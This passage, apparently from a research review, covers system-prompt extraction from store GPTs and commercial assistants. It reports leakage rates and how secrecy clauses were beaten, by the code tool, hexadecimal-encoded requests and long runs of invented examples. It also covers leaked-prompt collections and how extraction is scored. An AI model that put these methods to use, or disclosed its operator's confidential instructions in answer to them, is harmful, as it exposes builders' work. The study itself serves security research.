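This comparison can't establish which features of a clause helped, because builders chose what to write, and those who wrote long clauses may have taken other precautions too. It may also be missing the best clauses, since nobody has read those of the 53 GPTs that never revealed their instructions.

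Some GPTs with a detailed clause against disclosure still gave up their instructions in response to a request that the clause listed as forbidden. The researchers suggest that this happens because a model chooses each token partly at random, so it does not always choose the most probable one. If they are right, a clause would make a leak less likely on each try but would not rule it out, and the same request might fail several times and then succeed.

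Yu and colleagues had earlier tried one popular clause in a more controlled test. It told the model never to write out its exact instructions and to answer "Sorry, bro! Not possible." They put this clause into two copies of OpenAI's image-making GPT, one with the code-running tool and one without. They also made two copies with the tool's requirements in an attached file and a similar clause to protect the file. Four team members experienced in such attacks then made ten attempts each on every copy.

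| Target | Code tool | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Off | Failed | 9th try | Failed | Failed |
| Instructions | On | 7th try | 2nd try | 5th try | 9th try |
| File | Off | 4th try | 1st try | 8th try | 6th try |
| File | On | 3rd try | 1st try | 4th try | 5th try |

Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the experts got past the clause in all cases. Each of the four copies did reveal its instructions to at least one expert, but not every expert succeeded. With the code tool off, three of the four experts failed to get the instructions, and the fourth needed nine tries. When the tool is on, an attacker can ask the assistant to run a calculation on its own instructions, which can lead the model to write them out. The team advised builders to turn the tool off if they had no use for it.

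The clause protecting the files had another gap. It forbade the assistant to hand over the file but did not mention the instructions. When the experts asked for the instructions, the assistant sometimes treated the file as part of them and disclosed it.

Builders seem to have copied such clauses from one another. Among the 500 most used GPTs on 20 March 2024, Zhang and colleagues found seven that answered their requests with the same "Sorry, bro!" and another 17 that said only that they were a GPT and that their name was GPT. The team could not recover the instructions of any of these 24. Together with the results from the four experts, this suggests that a copied clause can withstand a script that sends a standard request but fail against someone who keeps changing the approach. Anyone who finds a way around a popular clause can also try it on every GPT that has it.

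More recently, Wu and colleagues wrote a clause with the same bare statement as its fixed reply. On copies of store GPTs, it reduced the best attack's success rate from 96.3% to zero. That is the best result for any clause in these studies, but the clause included examples of common attacks from the same collection the team used to test it. An attacker who knows the clause could look for an attack it doesn't cover.

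### Why the percentages do not form a trend

These rates don't reliably show whether GPTs have become better at keeping their instructions secret, because the teams tested different kinds of assistants, on different models, with different numbers of tries. The rates also did not fall steadily. They went from 97% in 2023 (Yu and colleagues) to 90% in early 2024 (Zhang and colleagues), 98.9% in the second half of 2024, and 80% in late 2025 (Wu and colleagues).

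#### Number of tries

Suppose that a request has the same chance p of working each time and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A request that works one time in four will work at least once in three tries 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), and at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The number of tries allowed can matter a lot when an assistant has a secrecy clause. In Yu and colleagues' test, experts made 16 attempts, one per expert and copy, and 13 succeeded within the limit of ten tries. Only 4 would have succeeded within three tries, the limit in the same team's survey of 216 GPTs.

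For store GPTs, the formula overstates how much repeated requests help, because some GPTs are more likely to leak than others. Zhang and colleagues repeated their request to the 973 GPTs that had not leaked the first time. If every GPT had an 87% chance of leaking, the second request should have worked on about 850 of them. It worked on 148, or 15%. Most GPTs apparently leak nearly every time or hardly ever, and extra tries matter mainly for those in between.

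In an invented population of 100 GPTs, 80 always leak their instructions, 10 leak one time in four and 10 never leak. A team that tries each GPT once should expect 82 or 83 to leak. With three tries each, it should expect about 86, and with ten, about 89. Two teams could therefore report rates several percentage points apart for the same assistants because they made different numbers of tries.

Attacks within a single conversation are not independent either. In pilot runs, Wu and colleagues found that after refusing one attack, a GPT was more likely to refuse similar requests, so they began a new conversation for every attempt and switched off ChatGPT's memory.

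Changing the request can work better than repeating it. Wu and colleagues tried 12 variants on the 19 GPTs that had resisted the basic request, and most did poorly. Three well-known jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character without restrictions, failed on all 19, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models against them. Writing the request in hexadecimal got 12 of the GPTs to reveal their instructions. The best variant, which placed a long series of invented examples before the request, worked on 16. Adding this variant raises the leakage rate for the top-ranked GPTs from 80% to 97%, the same rate Yu and colleagues reported two years earlier.

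#### Choice of assistants

Popular assistants seem to be somewhat better protected. Ogundoyin and colleagues ranked the GPTs in each category by a score that combined conversations, ratings and reviews, and compared the top 35%, the middle 30% and the bottom 35%. The least popular GPTs generally leaked more, with 95% to 100% of them leaking in some categories. The comparison is useful because one team sent the same request to all three groups. The result fits the low figure for top-ranked GPTs in Wu and colleagues' count, though the difference in models could also explain that figure.

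Zhang and colleagues found that 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily use. The percentage of assistants that reveal their instructions can therefore be very different from the percentage of conversations held with such assistants. None of the six teams weighted its result by use.

An assistant's tools can also affect whether it leaks its instructions. In Yu and colleagues' survey, all 120 GPTs with the code-running tool leaked theirs, and the six that didn't leak were all among the 96 without it. If the tool made no difference, the chance that all six would lack it would be about 0.7%. Su and colleagues deliberately favoured GPTs with such tools, so their 92% may be higher than a random sample from the same period would have given.

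#### Model version

A builder called Forward Thinking had written clauses that supposedly stopped 99% of attackers. In May 2024, after OpenAI moved GPTs to its new model GPT-4o, all of this builder's best-protected GPTs disclosed their instructions in response to a three-word request. The builder advised others to take their GPTs down until OpenAI fixed the fault, and soon afterwards reported that it appeared to have done so. Another user doubted this, having just seen ChatGPT output its own system prompt in a casual conversation. This is only one builder's experience, but surveys taken in the days before and after the change of model might have given quite different results.

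In the only series of measurements over time, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on the 500 most used GPTs from March to August 2024 and obtained 21 weekly snapshots. Their success in extracting instructions fell by more than 10% from March, then rose again between 10 and 17 April. The team compared the lists for successive weeks and attributed the rise to different assistants entering the top 500.

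Following the same assistants avoids the problem. After nine weeks, 317 GPTs had been on every list. Of these, 229 had leaked every time, 44 had never leaked, and 10 had leaked at first and then stopped. After 21 weeks, 196 GPTs had been on every list. Of these, 110 had leaked every time, 12 had never leaked, and 36 had leaked at first and then stopped.

Nearly a fifth of the most consistently popular GPTs became harder to extract instructions from in under half a year. Zhang and colleagues thought that builders were improving their protection. Some probably were, and 36 of the 196 GPTs had changed their instructions during the study. But the switch to GPT-4o came in the middle of the series of tests, and a researcher who can only chat with a GPT can't tell whether its builder wrote a better protective clause or the new model is better at obeying the old one. A researcher could separate the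 two effects by putting the same instructions into a private GPT, leaving them unchanged, and repeating the same requests whenever OpenAI changes the model.

Ogundoyin and colleagues asked 135 GPTs which model they ran on, to see whether the model affected their resistance to attacks. Of these, 21 had resisted all seven attacks in the study, which included requests for malicious code and phishing emails, and 114 had resisted none. Every GPT that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The team concluded that the model alone did not explain the difference and credited the builders' precautions.

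That may be right, but the answers are poor evidence for it. The team had updated its data on the GPTs in February 2025, nine months after Forward Thinking reported that all of them ran on GPT-4o. Models are also often wrong about their own identity, as Zheng and colleagues found. And if all the GPTs did run on the same model, comparing them could not show what would happen on a different model.

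The same team sent its request for the system prompt to eight of OpenAI's standard ChatGPT models, and none complied. Builders' instructions were apparently easier to get than OpenAI's own at the time. OpenAI may have trained the models to treat the two kinds of text differently, or the difference may be due to the wording of this one request.

### Assistants on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have counted how many store GPTs give up their instructions when running on models released in 2026. The latest count is by Wu and colleagues, who say that GPTs ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking at the time of their tests. All three models were released in 2024 or 2025.

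Zheng and colleagues published results in January 2026 that included newer models such as GPT-5.2-codex, but they questioned the models directly, not through store GPTs. Their results therefore can't be converted into a leakage rate for thousands of GPTs with different instructions and secrecy clauses.

The older counts may be too high or too low for today's assistants. A newer model may follow a secrecy clause more reliably, or it may be more likely to carry out the complicated tasks that disguise a request for its instructions. Builders have also had time to add secrecy clauses, and many of the GPTs in the early samples have disappeared. More than a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 were gone before the team could test them.

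OpenAI is about to retire most GPTs in the public store, so a team that wanted figures comparable to the existing counts would have to test the assistants within days or work with the smaller number that OpenAI is keeping for longer.

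## How collections of real and synthetic prompts are made

Once OpenAI has retired most GPTs, anyone studying their instructions will have to rely largely on texts that people have already saved. Many of these texts are in *prompt collections*, which are public sets of system prompts. The best-known collections are folders of text files on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code. Anyone can propose an addition, and the folder's maintainer decides whether to accept it.

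Leaked texts come from people who extracted or reconstructed them, official texts from the operators themselves, and donated texts from people who wrote prompts to share. Researchers often use all three. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024), *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) use such collections. The table gives the number of texts each paper took from each source.

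| Source | Keeper | Type of text | Texts used | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs | linexjlin | Leaked, from GPTs | 79 | Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov |
| chatgpt_system_prompt | LouisShark | Leaked, from GPTs and ChatGPT | 1,179 | Neumann and colleagues |
| leaked-system-prompts | jujumilk3 | Leaked, from commercial products | 41 | Neumann and colleagues |
| CL4R1T4S | Pliny | Leaked, from commercial products | 66 | Patsakis and colleagues |
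| system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools | x1xhlol (Lucas Valbuena) | Mostly leaked, from commercial products | 112 | Patsakis and colleagues |
| system_prompts_leaks | asgeirtj (Ásgeir Thor Johnson) | Mostly leaked, some official | 231 | Patsakis and colleagues |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | Fatih Kadir Akın | Donated | 153 | Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov |
| Release notes for Claude | Anthropic | Official | 9 | Neumann and colleagues |
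| grok-prompts | xAI | Official | 4 | Neumann and colleagues |
| Azure documentation | Microsoft | Official templates | 17 | Neumann and colleagues |

The numbers are sometimes smaller than the full collections. Neumann and colleagues, for example, started with the most popular collections and skipped any prompts they already had, so the collections they reached later contributed fewer.

### How entries arrive

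#### Leaked prompts

The linexjlin collection holds instructions from GPTs. According to the introduction to *GPTs*, its maintainer copied most of them from another source, received some from other users and personally extracted others. Star History's *linexjlin/GPTs*, a page that tracks the collection's popularity, dates it to November 2023, the month GPTs launched. The collection was the top trending project on GitHub on 11 December 2023, a month before the GPT Store opened, and had 32,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by November 2026.

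The largest set of GPT instructions in the table comes from LouisShark's collection. Neumann and colleagues took 1,179 prompts from it, 1,107 of which belonged to GPTs. Those GPT prompts make up 85% of the 1,309 prompts in their data set.

Other collectors focus on the system prompts of commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Star History's *jujumilk3/leaked-system-prompts* dates the jujumilk3 collection to May 2023, before GPTs existed. Ecosyste.ms' *CL4R1T4S* dates the CL4R1T4S collection to March 2025. The collection's keeper, who goes by Pliny, argues in *CL4R1T4S* that hidden instructions affect what the public believes, and asks people to send in anything they have leaked, extracted or reverse-engineered. The collection can therefore mix exact copies with reconstructions. Contributors give the model's name and version, and the date of extraction "if known".

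The x1xhlol collection has more than 30,000 lines of prompts from over 30 AI tools, according to *Security notice*, a page of its documentation on Mintlify. Another page there asks sponsors to support the maintainer's work, which includes finding new prompts and checking submissions. The asgeirtj collection covers Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, and its entries come from public sources and users, according to SourcePulse's *system_prompts_leaks*. Mintlify's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the collection for learning to write prompts and for research.

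People who keep these collections copy from public sources and from one another, so a text that appears in three collections was not necessarily extracted by three people. Patsakis and colleagues treat agreement between collections as evidence that a text is faithful to the original. This would be good evidence if the extractions were independent, but copying could spread a single bad extraction to every collection.

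#### Official prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbot in its release notes, with dated versions going back to July 2024. Willison (2026) had Claude Code split this archive into a file for each model and order the versions by publication date, so that readers can see which lines changed between, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, publishes prompts on GitHub, which records each change automatically. Neumann and colleagues used this record to follow one week in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line, and on 15 July it added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Someone who extracted Grok's prompt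 once that week would have seen only one of these versions.

Microsoft's texts are different because they are templates for its Azure customers, and products don't have to use them unchanged. They average 616 characters, compared with 11,714 for Anthropic's prompts. Neumann and colleagues put both companies' texts under "official channels", along with two prompts from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The label is based on who released a text, so a text in this group may be only a suggestion, or only part of what the model receives.

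#### Donated prompts

Akın started Awesome ChatGPT Prompts in 2022. Contributors submit their own prompts, and the proposals listed on GitHub's *Pull requests* page in spring 2024 included one for a programming teacher and one for an assistant that answers only yes or no. Most entries address a chatbot in the first person ("I want you to act as...") because people wrote them to paste into a chat. The prompts are therefore real, but they are poor evidence of what operators write.

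Researchers nevertheless use them as system prompts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov count 153, while Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, count 151. Some contain text never meant for a model. One entry, which tells the chatbot to play an AI trying to escape from a computer, opens with a long warning to the human reader not to run dangerous commands. Unless a researcher removes the warning, the model receives it as part of its instructions.

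### Turning files into a data set

Collected prompts need a good deal of work before anyone can count or compare them, and Patsakis and colleagues describe this work in detail. Between 17 June and 11 July 2026, they gathered files from CL4R1T4S, the x1xhlol and asgeirtj collections, and a smaller collection called System-Prompts. They recorded which saved version of each collection they used, so other researchers can retrieve the same files even if the collections have since changed.

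#### Removing what is not a prompt

The team removed introductions, licences, scripts and the documentation that comes with Claude Code. They also removed files that defined tools in a machine-readable format and contained no instructions in ordinary language. This left 407 files from 62 companies.

The figures for the four collections (66, 112, 231 and 30) add up to 439, which is 32 too many. The paper describes the last three as counts of "coded" files but the 66 for CL4R1T4S simply as files. If 66 is the number before the removal, 34 of those files must have remained for the total to be right.

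Researchers have some choice in what they count as a prompt. Many products send tool definitions to the model before the user's first message, so a researcher could reasonably count these as part of the system prompt. Including them would make the prompts longer and increase the share of their text that is about tools.

#### Finding near-duplicates

Two copies of the same prompt are rarely identical, because one may have an extra heading or a missing line. Patsakis and colleagues therefore broke each file into all its sequences of five consecutive words and compared the sequences of every two files from the same company:

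J = (sequences in both files) / (sequences in either file)

This measure, the *Jaccard similarity*, is 1 for identical sets of sequences and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The team counted two files as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.85.

The instructions of Cellar Guide, the invented wine assistant, show how the measure works. They have 17 words (*Suggest three wines for the dish. Recommend the house label first whenever it is a reasonable match.*) and therefore 13 five-word sequences. Suppose a second collector's copy has "good" instead of "reasonable". That word occurs in two sequences, so the copies share 11 of the 15 distinct sequences that appear in either one. J is 11/15, or 0.73, and the two copies would count as different prompts.

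Longer texts can differ in more words without J falling below 0.85. In a prompt of 1,000 words, up to 16 scattered words could differ, assuming that no five-word sequence occurs twice. The threshold therefore suits the long prompts of commercial products better than the short instructions of many GPTs.

Patsakis and colleagues linked all the files that were near-duplicates of one another, directly or through a third file, into clusters. They made an exception for files whose names referred to different models. Anthropic had released prompts for an Opus and a Sonnet model on the same day with a similarity of 0.97, and the team wanted to keep both. They ended up with 29 clusters that contained 66 files. Counting each cluster once gives

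407 − 66 + 29 = 370

distinct documents. The team kept the duplicates in the data set but labelled them, so that later users could count either way.

The 370 documents are distinct but not all independent. If a short prompt appears whole inside a much longer one, J is low because most of the longer file has no counterpart in the shorter one. For such cases, the team used *containment*, the share of one file's sequences that also occur in the other. They compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked prompts for the same models. Each pair counts as two of the 370 documents, although in four of the pairs the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the official text's sequences. In the fifth, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%.

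The comparison also helps test the leaked files, but only a small part of them. The official prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Even if every matching passage is genuine, the official text confirms only about an eighth of the leaked text.

#### Labelling source and date

Patsakis and colleagues labelled 31 of the 407 files as official. All 31 are copies of Anthropic's published prompts that the keeper of the asgeirtj collection had stored among the leaks, so treating the whole folder as leaked would have mislabelled them. The other 376 files share one label for leaked and reconstructed prompts, although text taken from a program's files is much more reliable than a model's account of its own prompt.

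Neumann and colleagues verified the wording of eleven community prompts against the public code of the open-source programs they came from.

A series of leaked files is an unreliable history of a product. The date on a file may be when someone extracted the prompt or when the file was added to the collection, and the operator may have written the prompt months earlier. The files may also contain different parts of a prompt. Patsakis and colleagues found that leaked versions of Claude's prompt differed from one to the next by about 15,000 words on average, counting additions and deletions, while the official versions differed by 1,300 to 1,400 words. Anthropic may have changed the unpublished parts more than the published ones, but some of the difference is probably because people extracted different parts of the prompts.

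Cleaning can make prompts even harder to date. Neumann and colleagues deleted web addresses, version numbers and timestamps to group their prompts by topic. They also machine-translated the non-English prompts into English. These steps suited that purpose, but someone studying how prompts change over time, or how builders phrase their rules, would need the original files.

### Writing 26,000 prompts by machine

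Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov needed many thousands of system prompts to train a model that guesses a hidden prompt from an assistant's ordinary answers. They knew of no large, representative public set, so they made a *synthetic* one, meaning that a model wrote the prompts. They called it Synthetic GPTs and made it as follows:

1. They collected the names and public descriptions of 26,000 GPTs from GPTs Hunter, an independent directory.
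2. They gave each name and description to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The accompanying message cast it as an expert at making GPTs and asked for a description of the assistant in about 200 tokens of English, beginning with the words "GPT Description:".
3. They used each reply as the system prompt of an imaginary assistant.
4. They set aside 25,000 of these prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

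The names and descriptions are real, but nothing else in the set comes from a builder. GPT-3.5 was not given the instructions of any of these assistants. It was also prompted for a *description* of the assistant, not instructions to it, which affected the style of the whole set.

For comparison, the team made a much smaller set called Real GPTs from the linexjlin collection. They removed the non-English prompts, which left 79, and used 50 to adjust their model and 29 to test it. Jiang and colleagues later used all 79, along with 50 of the synthetic prompts, to test a defence against extraction.

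Real GPTs needed more cleaning. One of its prompts, for an assistant called HumanWriterGPT, still includes the standard opening that OpenAI places before a builder's instructions, which accounts for 88 of the prompt's 179 words. Another prompt tells the assistant to give its name as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Either a builder pasted Copilot's leaked prompt into a GPT, or a collector filed it with the GPTs by mistake.

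### A real prompt and a synthetic one

Jiang and colleagues print an example from each set. The real prompt belongs to DevRel Guide, an assistant for companies building good relations with outside software developers. The synthetic prompt is for Bashy, which explains shell commands, typed commands that control a computer.

| | DevRel Guide (real) | Bashy (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Introduces the assistant as a specialized GPT that gives empathetic, current advice | Starts with "GPT Description:" and the assistant's full name |
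| Main task | Advise start-ups and large firms on building a team and measuring its success | Explain what each part of a command does |
| Further details | Use the internet and specialist sources; explain hard topics with examples and analogies | Suggest a shorter notation, or a longer and clearer one |
| Direct commands to the model | None | None |
| Secrecy clause | None | None |
| Oddity | Mentions a new profile picture with an avocado theme | Ends by recommending the assistant to beginners and experts alike |

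The two texts are surprisingly similar. Both describe the assistant in the third person and contain more praise than instruction. A model probably wrote DevRel Guide's prompt too, since OpenAI's drafting chatbot rewrites a GPT's instructions whenever the builder asks for a change. Successive requests from the builder would explain why the prompt mentions a new profile picture, which is of no use to a model answering questions, and says that the assistant can "now" handle queries about user feedback.

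Other real prompts are unlike anything in the synthetic examples. One for a front-end developer has headings and numbered rules. The assistant must answer in the language of the question and never say that it does not know something. If the topic is unfamiliar, it must search the internet instead. A model given only this GPT's name and description would be unlikely to produce the ban on admitting ignorance.

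The clearest measured difference between real and synthetic prompts is length. The synthetic prompts in one test set average 192 tokens (roughly 1,000 characters), while the 1,107 GPT prompts that Neumann and colleagues took from LouisShark's collection average 2,841 characters. Real prompts seem to be nearly three times as long, although a few very long ones may have raised the average. The average for real prompts also comes from a different collection than Real GPTs.

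Length also affected how much of the real prompts Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov could use. They limited their model to 256 tokens, which was enough for most of the synthetic prompts. The front-end developer's prompt, as they print it, breaks off mid-sentence, probably because of this limit. If other real prompts were as long as those in LouisShark's collection, the team often worked with only the beginning of a prompt.

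Nobody appears to have compared how often secrecy clauses occur in real and synthetic prompts. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* classified 2,157 of 10,000 store GPTs as having one. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov print synthetic prompts for four assistants, which give programming advice, refine users' ideas, explain shell commands and plan the distribution of goods. None has a secrecy clause. This is weak evidence by itself, because at the store's rate four real GPTs would all lack one about 38% of the time. But GPT-3.5 was unlikely to add any, since the message did not ask for one and public descriptions rarely mention secrecy. The researchers had to add a secrecy clause themselves to show its effect on one of these prompts.

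### When synthetic prompts are useful

Synthetic prompts are common in research on language models. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 129 public sets of prompts of all kinds, most of which consist of users' requests or training examples. People wrote the prompts in 52 sets, models generated them in 41, and researchers derived 35 sets from existing data. The origin of the remaining set is unknown.

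A researcher who writes or generates a prompt knows exactly what it says, so in a test of extraction the recovered text can be compared with the original word for word. A leaked prompt is itself the result of an extraction and may be missing text. A researcher can still put it into a new assistant and use it as a known prompt, but the test then measures only how well that text can be recovered, whether or not any operator ever used it.

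Synthetic prompts also avoid most questions about the right to reuse someone else's text. For *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 20 prompts with different roles and styles so that they would not need leaked or legally ambiguous ones. They wanted to find out whether two conversations had come from an assistant with the same hidden prompt, for example to link scams by the same gang.

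A synthetic set can include controlled variants of a prompt, which are rare among leaked prompts. In the same study, the team chose five of the 20 prompts at random and made four versions of each: one with only the first and last sentences, two paraphrases, and a summary of at most two sentences. These 20 versions brought the set to 40 prompts, which the team combined with six models to produce 240,000 conversations. Because the team knew which prompt was used in each conversation, it could test whether a small change in wording made an assistant harder to recognize.

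Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used this control to study length. They had GPT-3.5 write prompts of about 100, 300 and 400 tokens, and the results averaged 108, 277 and 433 tokens. In a leaked set, long prompts may also have more rules, better protection or more professional authors, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of these other differences.

The main argument against synthetic prompts is that they contain what a model predicts an operator would write. For Cellar Guide, GPT-3.5 would have received the name and the description "Finds a wine for any meal". It would probably have written about grape varieties, food and the user's taste. Neither the name nor the description shows that the merchant wanted the house label first, so the synthetic prompt would lack the only instruction of interest to someone studying what operators hide from users.

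This also makes a synthetic prompt easier to reconstruct than a real one. A model that predicts the usual qualities of a wine assistant will come close to a prompt that lists only those qualities, but it will miss an unusual rule. A good score on synthetic prompts may therefore overstate how much an attacker would learn about a real assistant. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found that their model, trained on the synthetic set, reproduced the wording of real prompts much less closely than that of synthetic ones.

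A team can reduce the problem by developing a method on synthetic prompts and then trying it on real assistants. White and colleagues did this with the chatbots of five airlines. Unlike with the synthetic prompts, they did not know what the airlines' prompts said, so they could only check whether their method recognized two conversations as coming from the same airline. They could not have known if an airline had changed its prompt between conversations.

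### Which prompts are missing from leaked sets

Leaked prompts contain rules that no model would invent, but they are not a fair sample of the prompts in use. The most obvious bias is toward assistants whose prompts are easy to extract. Based on the counts in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, a collector who made only plain requests to those 10,000 GPTs would have obtained 9,515 sets of instructions, and 1,672 of these (17.6%) had a secrecy clause. The true share was 21.6%. The collector would have slightly underestimated how common such clauses were, but would have missed every clause that worked against plain requests.

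Popular products are also overrepresented, because collectors look for prompts that other people want to read. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 210 of the 407 files and 60 other companies for the rest, so an average over all the files depends heavily on two companies. For some comparisons, the researchers used only the longest file for each company and type of product, which left 95 documents. This prevents the two companies from dominating, but it favours long prompts.

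Researchers further favor popular prompts when they choose which collections to study. Neumann and colleagues searched GitHub for collections of system prompts and accepted only those with at least 5,000 stars. This selection shows well what the community reads and imitates, but it is less likely to include small businesses' assistants. Even the 1,107 GPT prompts are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPTs in public directories.

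Most of the collected prompts are also in English. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov discarded prompts in other languages, and Patsakis and colleagues found no file in their corpus that was substantially in another language. The second result reflects how prompts are collected more than which languages the world's chatbots use. An assistant for Japanese tax law may well have a Japanese prompt, but that prompt will reach these data sets only if somebody extracts it and sends it to a largely English-speaking community.

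A prompt's age is harder to tell, because the files alone may not show when the builder wrote it or whether it was still in use when someone extracted it. The 79 prompts in Real GPTs come from about the first six months after GPTs launched, since Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published their paper in May 2024. The builders were early adopters writing for the models of the time, so a researcher who uses the set today is testing new methods on old prompts.

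Some of these biases affect public data in general. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that most of the prompts in their 129 sets were in English and came from Western platforms, and that prompts from inside companies were scarce. Outsiders cannot extract the prompt of an assistant that only a firm's employees can use, and the firm has little reason to publish it. Synthetic prompts generated from a public directory do not fill this gap, because the directory does not include such assistants.

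## How known prompts are used to test extraction

Researchers can put a prompt from a collection into a model of their own, try to extract it, and compare the result with the original. They can also add a defence and measure its effect. When they attack an assistant in a live store, they don't have the original, so they have to work out whether the text they recovered is real.

### The procedure

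A typical test has five steps:

1. Take a prompt from a collection, or have a model write one.
2. Install it as the system prompt of a model that the researchers control or rent.
3. Send the model queries, either from a fixed list or from a program that adapts them to earlier replies.
4. Combine the replies into a single guess at the prompt, or keep each reply as a separate guess.
5. Score the guess against the true text.

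Careful researchers repeat the test with no prompt installed. Any similarity between the output and the known prompt then comes from chance or from what the model would have written anyway.

Testing extraction on known prompts has advantages over attacking live assistants besides knowing the true text. Other teams can repeat the test if the model is still available, and they can change one thing at a time, such as the secrecy clause. The attacks also don't touch anyone's running service, so they don't expose any builder's secrets.

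The main disadvantage is that the test assistant may differ from the one people use. A rented model runs outside an app store, and its prompt may be shorter, older or more predictable than those of working assistants.

### Scoring a recovered text

Suppose the wine merchant had written these instructions:

*Answer only questions about wine. Suggest the house Rioja first.*

An attacker recovers this:

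*Answer questions about wine. Suggest the Rioja first.*

The extracted text contains eight of the prompt's ten words, in the right order, and adds nothing. Whether this counts as a leak depends on how the extraction is scored.

The strictest score is *exact match*, but researchers define it differently. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito count a guess as a match if every sentence of the prompt appears somewhere in it, so an added polite opening or a numbered list doesn't affect the result. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* requires the whole guess to be identical to the prompt, and uses a separate score, *substring match*, for guesses that contain the whole prompt in one piece. The recovered wine text does not count as a match under any of these definitions.

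*Approximate match* allows small differences. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, or LCS, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito count a guess as a match if

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

where the bars stand for length in tokens. The fraction on the left is the *recall*, or the share of the prompt that the guess contains. Dividing by the length of the guess gives the *precision*, which falls if the guess contains text that isn't in the prompt. The F1 score combines the two:

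F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some researchers calculate F1 from shared tokens, regardless of order. BLEU, another common score, counts shared phrases of several words, so rewording lowers it more.

*Jaccard overlap*, which Patsakis and colleagues calculated from five-word sequences to find near-duplicates, also works with single words:

J = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

P and G are the sets of words in the two texts.

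*Cosine similarity* is meant to capture meaning. A model turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It depends on the embedding model, so the table below uses plain word counts instead.

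| Measure | Calculation for the wine example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Neither sentence appears whole | 0 |
| LCS recall | 8 of the prompt's 10 words | 0.80 |
| LCS precision | 8 of the guess's 8 words | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 | 0.89 |
| Approximate match | 0.80 is below 0.90 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap, single words | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard overlap, five-word sequences | 1 / 9 | 0.11 |
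| Cosine similarity of word counts | 8 / √(10 × 8) | 0.89 |

The recovered text is missing the words "only" and "house". "Only" restricted what the assistant may discuss, and "house" expressed the merchant's commercial preference. Without them, the text describes an assistant that answers questions about wine and favors Rioja, which a visitor could have learned by chatting with it. None of the scores gives these two words more weight than "the" or "about".

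The problem is worse for longer prompts. If a guess at a 500-word prompt missed the same two words, recall would be 99.6% and the guess would pass as an approximate match. It would still pass with up to 50 words missing. A high score therefore shows that most of the text leaked, but someone has to read the differences to know whether the operator's secrets leaked too.

### The first systematic test

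Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito set the pattern for this research in 2023. They used three sets of prompts, none of them leaked: instructions written by a model, opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and the 153 donated role-playing prompts of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. The paper says the first set had 500 prompts and the second had 200, but a result such as 87.6% for the second set fits 500 prompts and is impossible with 200, because 87.6% of 200 is not a whole number.

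The researchers installed each prompt in 11 models and sent up to 105 requests, or 15 for GPT-4 to save money. The prompts had no secrecy clause and the models had no added defence. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered from six of the models.

| Model | Donated prompts, exact | Donated prompts, approximate | Average of three sets, exact | Average of three sets, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
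| Alpaca-7B | 60.1 | 77.8 | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 71.9 | 97.4 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 14.4 | 76.5 | 44.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 47.7 | 94.1 | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.8 | 81.0 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 68.0 | 94.1 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

The measured success rate depends a good deal on the score used. Extraction from Llama-2-chat-7B succeeded for 22 of the 153 donated prompts by the exact measure and 117 by the approximate one. The extracted versions of the other 95 may differ from the originals only in capitals and spacing, or may lack up to a tenth of the text, and the percentages don't distinguish these cases.

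#### Choosing the right guess

An attacker who sends 105 requests gets 105 candidates and has to choose one without seeing the true prompt. The researchers made the choice with the small language model, f, that they had trained to judge extractions by their agreement with one another. Because the order in which f reads the others can affect its estimate, they averaged over different orders:

P(eᵢ) = average over orders π of f(eᵢ | π(the other extractions))

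The attack outputs the candidate with the highest P, along with P as a measure of confidence. On Alpaca-7B, about 80% of confident guesses were correct, a lower share than on most models.

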